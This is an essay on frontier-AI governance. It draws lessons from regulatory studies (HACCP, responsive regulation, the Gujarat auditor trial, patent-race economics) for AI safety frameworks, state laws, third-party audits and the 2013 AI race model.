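| Tool | When it works | What it might look like for AI |
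|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Firms work in similar ways and the technology is stable | Developers must use a named training method |
| Performance standard | The regulator can measure the result | Safeguards may fail in at most 1 in 5,000 attempts |
| Management-based regulation | Neither condition holds | Developers must write a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it |

American meat inspectors used to inspect carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal *Salmonella*. Laboratory tests do, but the meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. Under rules issued in 1996, each plant has to identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it, and decide in advance what to do if something exceeds the limit. This system is called "hazard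 analysis and critical control points" (HACCP).

Frontier AI fits the third row of the table quite well. Nobody can measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the technology changes within months. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, which matters for whether the regulator should approve plans in advance, a choice Coglianese and Lazer discuss. American regulators didn't approve fish processors' plans in advance, apparently because they had too little money for the number of plants, while their better-funded Canadian counterparts did. A government could probably afford to review every frontier developer's plan, if it could hire people able to judge them.

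### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs *C*, and then whether to carry out the plan. It learns *M*, its net gain from carrying out the plan, only if it plans, and *M* may be negative. It expects a penalty *P*₁ if it doesn't plan and *P*₂ if it plans but doesn't follow through. It will carry out the plan if *M* is greater than −*P*₂, and it will plan if the gain it expects from planning, minus *C*, is greater than −*P*₁.

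In their example, a firm that plans has a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement that saves it $1 million. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If planning also has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a danger that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected gain becomes $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000. If planning costs $60,000, the firm is $160,000 better off not planning, and it will plan only if the expected penalty for not doing so is larger than that. An AI developer has a similar choice when it decides whether to test for an ability whose discovery would delay a release.

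The early evidence from HACCP was mixed. In 2000 and 2001 the US Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants closely and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the plant had not analysed its hazards fully. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Even so, *Salmonella* on raw meat fell by between 10 and 60 per cent, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that other changes may have contributed to the improvement.

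Toxic emissions may fall after a state passes a planning law for reasons unrelated to the law. Massachusetts thought its law on toxic chemicals was at least partly responsible for an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in the 14 states that had adopted such laws with changes in the states that hadn't. This removes the effect of anything that changed for all plants alike. Reported releases fell by roughly 30 per cent more under the planning laws, but the difference lasted only about six years, perhaps because the plants had made the cheap improvements by then. Studies of this kind were rare, and a year earlier Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based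 Strategies*, had complained that hardly anyone had tried to bring together the few that existed.

### The enforcement pyramid and capture

Regulators also have to decide how to treat a firm that breaks the rules. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and move up through warnings and fines to prosecution and the loss of a licence only if the firm doesn't cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. The severe penalties at the top make persuasion work, but firms know that a regulator that can only shut them down will hardly ever do it.

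The pyramid depends on repeated dealings between the regulator and the firm. A nursing home that fails an inspection can improve before the next one. Starting with a friendly letter is much less attractive if a single violation could cause a catastrophe, so a regulator of dangerous AI models would want to begin further up the pyramid.

Ayres and Braithwaite knew that cooperation between regulators and firms could also lead to regulatory capture. They proposed giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations, and the right to sue. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar problem in management-based regulation. If the criteria for a good plan are vague, a captured inspector can interpret them in the firm's favour, but precise criteria remove the flexibility that is the reason for regulating this way.

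Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. They wanted evidence that the industry had moved policy away from the public interest and towards its own. They also pointed out that capture can weaken regulation, whereas Stigler had mainly worried about rules that keep out competitors. AI regulation could suffer from either problem, since licences might protect the largest developers from new rivals and a loose duty to plan might not restrain anyone.

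### Company frameworks and "Frontier AI Regulation"

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. In outline, the company tests its models against capability thresholds and commits to stronger safeguards or a pause if a model reaches one. This is very close to HACCP, which also uses limits, monitoring and corrective action. Anthropic instead credited the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Corporate policies seldom cite scholarship, so the absence of HACCP is only weak evidence that the companies overlooked it.

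The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, which also had an older record. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the chemical industry set up Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of safe management. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no real penalties for firms that ignored the codes.

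*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also argued that self-regulation would not be enough. Its 24 authors came from GovAI, AI companies, universities and think tanks. They gave three reasons for regulating frontier models in particular: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are unreliable, and models spread fast. For instance, users posted Meta's LLaMA on several websites within a week of its announcement. The paper recommended that governments support the development of safety standards, collect information from developers, and enforce the standards through fines or licences. A developer might need a licence to release a model widely, and perhaps even to train it.

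The standards Anderljung and colleagues propose are mostly duties to manage risk. A developer should assess a model's dangers, bring in outside experts, follow a set procedure for deciding on release, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. Their enforcement options resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, ranging from voluntary certification through public naming and fines to the loss of a licence. However, Anderljung and colleagues would use the stronger measures if AI becomes more dangerous, while Ayres and Braithwaite would use them if a particular firm refuses to cooperate.

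The paper has 286 references, including Stigler, Carpenter and Moss, and a standard textbook on regulation. It also cites a 2004 article by Coglianese, Richard Zeckhauser and Edward Parson about how regulators obtain information from firms that know more than they do. But it doesn't cite Coglianese and Lazer's article or *Responsive Regulation*. So Anderljung and colleagues had read Coglianese on regulators' lack of information but missed, or at least left out, his best-known work on how to regulate despite it.

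Anderljung and colleagues also use Stigler a little oddly. They cite him for the danger that a regulator without enough expertise will be captured, and suggest recruiting more AI experts. Stigler was mainly concerned with how much an industry has at stake, which hiring experts doesn't change. Licensing was one of his main examples, because established members of an occupation can use it to keep out newcomers. Anderljung and colleagues do recognise that licences could concentrate power, and they propose subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before officials can work for the companies they regulated. A reader of Stigler might still notice that eight of the authors listed an AI company among their affiliations. They were asking for tighter rules on those companies, but established firms can gain from strict rules.

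On the four-question test, the older work was clearly findable, since Coglianese and Lazer used the term "management-based regulation" in a December 2001 working paper. Anderljung and colleagues did not cite it. The first question is harder to answer, because they arrived at much the same tool but not at the conditions for choosing it. They also did not present the tool as new. They credited licensing to aviation, medicines and banking, and said that their internal controls could draw on existing corporate risk management. Strictly speaking, the paper isn't a reinvention, although it comes closer than Dafoe's agenda did.

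Using the older work would probably have changed some of the recommendations. The experience with HACCP suggests that a regulator needs people who can judge a plan as well as check that a firm is following it. The older work would also have suggested requiring developers to get their risk-management plans approved, an option between fines after the event and a licence for each model.

### Later engagement with regulatory studies

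GovAI's researchers filled much of this gap within a year. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) draw on decades of work on regulatory approaches to consider how specific AI rules should be. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and having officials and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them. They also recommend making the requirements more specific as regulators learn more.

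One of their sources, a 1992 article by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, gives an economic reason for starting this way. Rules cost more to write than principles but less to apply. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, and a principle costs 10 to write and 5 to apply. For *n* decisions, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the principle 10 + 5*n*, so the principle is cheaper for up to 22 decisions. That favours principles for a handful of AI developers and rules for thousands of restaurants. The case for principles is stronger still when a rule would soon go out of date.

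Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen had already described a "rolling-rule regime" in *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*. Under this regime, local units set their own environmental targets and report what happened, and regulators use the reports to revise the minimum standard for everyone.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that more rules may be better if these are wrong. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. America's meat inspectors were not good at judging plans, although they were always on site. British financial regulators relied heavily on principles before the crisis of 2008, and in 2009 Hector Sants, the head of the Financial Services Authority, concluded that this approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Schuett and colleagues call for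 governments to build expertise urgently, and without that expertise their approach would come close to self-regulation.

Scholars of regulation had meanwhile begun to write about frontier AI. Carpenter, who is also a historian of the US Food and Drug Administration, considered licensing with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use the term "approval regulation" for rules that make permission to sell a product depend on experiments. Its great advantage is that it forces a firm to produce information it might prefer not to have. A drug company can't avoid an unwelcome result by not running a trial, because it can't sell the drug without one. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that a simple version would suit frontier AI. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, whereas it is unclear what the regulated product would be for AI. Some of the harms are also too uncertain for anyone to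 know what a trial should measure. They thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation might overcome some of these problems.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend management-based regulation instead, as Coglianese had in a shorter piece the year before. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for fixed rules. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, wouldn't stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and might keep its developers from finding out that it did. They still accept fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when someone asks about self-harm. Their argument about the variety of uses is strongest for AI in general, but for the few companies at the frontier, a better argument is that nobody can yet measure the risk or say which precautions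 will still make sense next year.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued that borrowing from risk regulation brings "policy baggage". Risk regulation tends to look for ways to make a technology safe enough to use and to neglect the option of not using it. It also deals badly with harms that are hard to count, and it usually doesn't compensate the people who are hurt. Fry's *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) adds that some AI harms are not risks in Knight's sense, because nobody can calculate their odds. Compensation is of little use after a global catastrophe, but Kaminski's point about not using a technology matters a great deal for frontier AI, because a developer can have an excellent plan for managing a model that it should never have trained.

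### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York have both chosen management-based regulation for frontier AI, although neither law uses the term. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has required developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's law will do so from January 2027 for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sorted by the older typology, the main duties are:

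| Duty | Older category | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (both states) | Mandatory planning | Firms leave out hazards that outsiders are unlikely to find |
| Follow the framework (California) | Mandatory implementation | Firms promise less |
| Report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Disclosure | Firms don't recognise an incident or don't admit to it |
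| Protect whistleblowers (California) | A check on the firm's honesty | Staff may not know about the danger either |

Neither law sets a maximum level of risk or makes a developer get its framework approved. The New York legislature first passed a bill that also banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been a performance standard, though a vague and hard to measure one. Negotiations with the governor then brought the law closer to California's.

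Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that developers will make vaguer promises once the state can punish broken ones. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. If a company earns $500 million a year from an AI model, delaying its release by a month postpones about $42 million of revenue. Even if the company were certain to be caught, the fine alone wouldn't persuade it to run a test that might cause such a delay, though concern for its reputation or fear of lawsuits might.

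These laws improve on the Massachusetts law, which kept firms' plans confidential, by requiring companies to publish their AI frameworks. Outside researchers can read the frameworks, compare them and complain about them, which may partly make up for a shortage of expert officials. They can also test the prediction that companies will make vaguer promises by comparing each company's framework with its version from before the law took effect.

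## Private regulators and paid auditors

A government that can't hire enough people to judge developers' safety plans could license private experts to do it and make the developers pay. Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed an ambitious version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Jack Clark was then OpenAI's policy director, and Gillian Hadfield was a scholar of law and economics at Toronto who also had a post at OpenAI. They thought governments had too little money and technical skill to keep up with AI, and that self-regulation lacked political accountability.

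A private regulator has an obvious conflict of interest, because its customer is also the firm it has to restrain. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy on environmental auditors in India and found that it worked. Clark and Hadfield don't cite this earlier trial, and the audit schemes that Illinois and the White House adopted for AI in 2026 leave out most of the remedy.

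### How a regulatory market would work

Clark and Hadfield's scheme has five steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, but not how to achieve it.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate. Each has to show that its methods would achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires every firm in the industry to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. Firms choose by cost and efficiency, and can switch.
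4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients and enforces them, if necessary with fines.
5. The government measures the results and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Clark and Hadfield's main example is commercial drones. An attacker can make an AI model mistake a panda for a gibbon by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. An aviation agency could set a limit on how often such attacks succeed against drones. A private regulator might then keep a secret collection of attacks and test each client's model on it. The regulator would make more money if it found cheaper defences, so investors and engineers would have a reason to work on regulation. Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's safety team becoming a regulatory start-up.

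Making all private regulators meet a government target stops them from winning customers by being lenient only if the government can tell when one of them misses it. Attacks on drones might be frequent enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a government will tolerate one disaster in 10,000 years among each regulator's clients, and one regulator is so lax that its clients cause one every 1,000 years. That regulator still has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record after a decade. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes the expertise that the government lacked in the first place.

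Frontier AI also has very few developers. Clark and Hadfield admit that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI. Even with six developers and three regulators, a regulator might have two equally large clients, both of whom would know that it would lose half its income if either left.

### What Clark and Hadfield took from older work

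Clark and Hadfield used the regulatory literature far more than Dafoe had. They cite Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* and an earlier article by Braithwaite on "enforced self-regulation", in which a firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. They also cite Sharon Gilad on meta-regulation, in which the state oversees how firms regulate themselves and both sides revise their methods as they learn.

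Clark and Hadfield describe two existing schemes that resemble their proposal. Makers of medical devices can hire one approved auditor to satisfy the regulators of five countries, and officials sit in on some audits. The number of manufacturers taking part grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. In England and Wales, a 2007 law created a board that licenses the bodies that regulate lawyers. Clark and Hadfield say this arrangement has all the features of their proposal, although the regulators hardly compete in practice, because a barrister who wanted to be overseen by the solicitors' regulator would have to qualify as a solicitor.

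Clark and Hadfield's main additions were the deliberate use of competition to attract investment in regulatory technology, and the application to AI. They adapted earlier work and cited it rather than reinventing it. But they missed the relevance of one of their own sources. In 2016 Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill published an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of factories in global supply chains. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the factory's customer did. Clark and Hadfield cite the article only to show that companies outsource inspections.

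### Raters, accountants and aircraft engineers

Clark and Hadfield do discuss the conflict of interest at length in the case of credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead, around the time American regulators started using approved agencies' ratings in financial rules. A borrower then needed a good rating to sell its bonds to many banks and pension funds, and it was paying the agency that rated it. In the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies very quickly cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top rating to junk.

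Weak oversight was also to blame. A 2006 law barred the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from regulating credit rating agencies' methods. The SEC could threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, but the threat wasn't credible because so many rules depended on the ratings.

Many people who had nothing to sell also misjudged the housing market, so the crisis alone doesn't prove that payment biased the ratings. Better evidence comes from a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite. The study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

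Financial auditing has much stronger safeguards. *Financial Assurance*, by NTIA, a US government agency that was looking for models for AI accountability, describes how a separate body sets the standards and a certified professional checks the company's claims against them. But the company still hires the professional. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a body to oversee auditors and limited the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

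The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further and let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. Manufacturers had long paid the engineers who did this work, but the engineers reported directly to the FAA. Under a system introduced in the mid-2000s, a unit inside the company selected and managed them. Government investigators later found that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work for manufacturers, had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to press reports, Boeing managers had discouraged staff from reporting problems they had noticed with the flight software.

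Clark and Hadfield conclude that an independent firm would have done better than Boeing's own staff. It probably would have, because its engineers wouldn't have taken orders from Boeing's managers, but Boeing would still have been its customer.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. The written rules are strict. For instance, a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all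 the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that were eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. By random draw, 233 plants entered a reformed system and 240 stayed in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
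- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, chosen at random, on unannounced visits soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

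Near the end of the second year, the colleges also retested some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported with actual pollution in both groups:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit (all pollutants) | 29% | about 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
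| Readings for airborne particles that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |

Auditors in the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors apparently picked numbers just under the limit to show compliance without attracting attention.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the reform didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest auditors. This is also evidence against a pessimistic view in psychology that auditors close to their clients can't be impartial whatever the incentives.

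About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower in the reformed group. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. The improvement was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

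The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

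Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had a separate effect. They also give reasons to think the changes depend on one another. Auditors can simply keep the extra pay if nobody checks their work. Checks alone are weak if plants can still choose an auditor known for leniency, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover an honest audit. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. The trial lasted only two years, though, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

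### What the trial implies for regulatory markets

The trial had appeared in a leading economics journal more than six years before Clark and Hadfield's paper, so it was easy to find. They neither cited it nor reinvented its result. They recognised that private regulators might be lenient with their clients, and proposed that governments audit samples of the clients' transactions or try to break through a regulator's defences. These proposals resemble the colleges' retests. But under their scheme each firm would still choose its regulator and pay it directly, which are the two features that the trial removed.

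Drawing on the trial would therefore have changed the design, but it would also have weakened competition between regulators. Clark and Hadfield wanted firms to choose their regulators so that regulators would compete to become cheaper and better. A government could preserve some of that competition by collecting the fees itself and assigning more clients to regulators that do well in retests. Regulators would then compete to be accurate and would gain nothing by pleasing a particular client.

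*Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, still lets firms choose their regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023) comes closer to the Gujarat design. It models the market mathematically and warns against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because AI companies would adapt to how hard the regulators look. It recommends always paying them unless they miss something they should have found. It also notes that AI companies might buy the regulatory start-ups.

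### Audits of AI developers

AI audit researchers began to use evidence from other industries more systematically in 2022. In "Outsider Oversight", Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues surveyed financial, environmental and health audits and concluded that requiring audits achieves little unless someone also designs the institutions around them. In 2024 Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes to decide which audits of advanced AI a government should do itself. They recommended that public bodies take part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors would audit company governance and security under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this.

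Lawmakers have mostly preferred private auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, which supporters now call independent verification organisations, to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. This is a regulatory market in which developers are rewarded for buying certification rather than required to buy it. The reward could give developers more reason to choose a lenient certifier, because they would also get legal protection.

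In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Outsiders can therefore learn more than under the California and New York laws, which don't require audits. But developers also write the safety frameworks that the law requires. An auditor who only confirms that a company follows its framework would miss flaws in the framework itself, just as America's meat inspectors couldn't judge the plans themselves.

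The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives all the reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

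Compared with the Gujarat trial, the schemes look like this:

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The pollution board, in theory |
| Gujarat, reformed | Random draw | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Colleges that repeat a fifth of the readings |
| Regulatory markets | The firm, from a licensed list | The firm | The government, by measuring outcomes |
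| SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from a designated list | The developer | The attorney general, who can withdraw the designation |
| SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Readers of the published results |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer's own board committee |

In all the AI schemes, the audited firm picks and pays its auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Gujarat's 29 per cent rate of false audits may not carry over to AI, because a frontier developer's auditor would be much better known than a small engineering firm in Surat and would have more of a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with only a few auditors, but they say recent American experience, including that of the rating agencies, suggests it isn't enough without oversight.

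Retesting should be feasible for at least part of an AI audit. A government institute could rerun a fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, and the two sets of results would match more closely than pollution readings taken at a chimney ten days apart. An auditor's judgement that a company's security is adequate, or that its staff feel free to report problems, would be harder to check because there is no second reading to compare. Randomly assigning auditors is also harder when an auditor needs months to understand a developer's systems. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

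Even when an audit is honest, someone has to act on it. In Gujarat, the worst polluters cleaned up because the state pollution board was willing to cut off their electricity. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so an auditor reports problems to the company's board, which decides how to respond.

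## AI race models and the economics of patent races

A developer that stops to fix weak safeguards may lose its lead to a rival. Early AI governance researchers worried a lot about this, and their standard model of it came from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from FHI. Economists had been modelling patent races since the 1970s, but none of the report's seven references is to work in economics. Six are about advanced AI, and the seventh is Bostrom's paper on dangerous knowledge.

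### How the 2013 model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners, because cutting corners can add at most 1 to a team's score.

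A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They look for a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

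Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- It becomes more likely to win, by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Its expected loss is ε/*n*.

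In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, the loss is at least as large as the gain even at *s* = 1, and every team is completely safe.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, similar reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks.

If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its advantage Δ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to lower its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be slightly less than *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it stays behind. It stays behind as long as *se* is no more than Δ, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, again up to 1, without being overtaken.

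In a race between two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, both teams are completely safe when they have no information, because μ equals *en*. With private information, each team sets its safety level *s* to half its capability *x*, and the more capable team wins. The larger of two capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 1/3. With public information, the leader sets *s* equal to its lead, Δ. The average lead is also 2/3, but safety can't exceed 1, so any lead beyond 1 adds no safety. Average safety is therefore only 7/12, and the probability of disaster rises to 5/12.

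These and two other cases, all with two teams, give the following probabilities of disaster:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| μ = 1/2, *e* = 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 2/3 |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest, and concluded that "we'd be better off not knowing". They also found that enmity between teams always increases the danger and that adding teams usually does. They suggested encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and in some situations keeping capabilities secret. In the abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), they say more carefully that the results would point the way to safer development if they held up in more realistic models.

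### The same model as an auction

With *e* = 1, the private-information case is an auction. Let *c* be what a painting is worth to a bidder and let the score *c* − *s* be the bid. The highest bid wins, the winner gains the painting's value minus the bid, which is *s*, and the losers get nothing. The economist William Vickrey analysed this kind of sealed-bid auction in 1961. When values are uniformly distributed, each of *n* bidders offers (*n* − 1)/*n* of what the painting is worth to them and keeps 1/*n* as a margin. The formula in the 2013 report gives the same margin, *s* = *x*/*n*, when *e* = 1.

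Vickrey also showed that in this setting the seller would earn the same on average if the winner paid only the second-highest bid. The public-information case resembles that second-price auction, because the leader only has to beat the second team's capability. The winner's average margin, which here means its safety, should therefore be the same with private and public information, as it is in the second row of the table. The two differ in the first row only because a lead above 1 adds no further safety. An auction theorist would probably have quickly noticed that, at full enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only because safety has a maximum.

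The other cases fit less neatly. A team that doesn't know its own capability is like a bidder who has to choose a profit margin before finding out what the painting is worth, which would be unusual in an auction. If *e* is below 1, the losers get part of the winner's gain, as though the bidders owned shares in one another, an arrangement auction theorists had also studied. In the footnote where he mentioned patent races, Dafoe also listed auctions among the relevant economic models, but he did not say that this model was an auction.

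### What economists knew about races

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays for its research at the start. The more a firm spends, the sooner it can expect to make the discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. As more firms join, each spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner. Each firm spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it ignores how much its effort reduces its rivals' chances.

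Economists who study contests found a similar pattern. In Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In equilibrium, each of *n* identical firms spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize. If the prize is $100 million, two firms spend $25 million each, or $50 million in total, while five firms spend $16 million each, or $80 million in total.

In an all-pay auction, the biggest spender always wins and everyone loses what they spent. Two equal rivals for a $100 million prize spend $100 million between them on average. If the prize is worth only half as much to one of them, the average total falls to $37.5 million, because the weaker rival often doesn't compete and the stronger one can spend less and still win.

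Firms in a patent race spend their research money whether or not they win, but a losing team in the 2013 model isn't harmed by its own carelessness, because it never builds its AI. The expected loss from cutting safety by ε is only ε/*n*, which shrinks as more teams enter. With no information, each team therefore takes more risk when there are more rivals, whereas each of Loury's firms invests less in research. The 2013 result about the number of teams depends on leaving out the cost of research, and it is not simply an old result about patents.

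Even the 2013 model has an exception in which more teams make disaster less likely. With private information, *e* = 1/2 and μ = 6, the probability of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Economists had also studied how a race depends on the size of the lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a tiny head start can be enough to keep a rival from entering. Suppose the research is profitable for one firm, but two firms that both carried on to the end would expect to lose money. Experience makes discovery more likely, and firm A can start a day before firm B. If both entered and continued, A would be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival. B can foresee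 that it would have to quit at that point, so it never starts.

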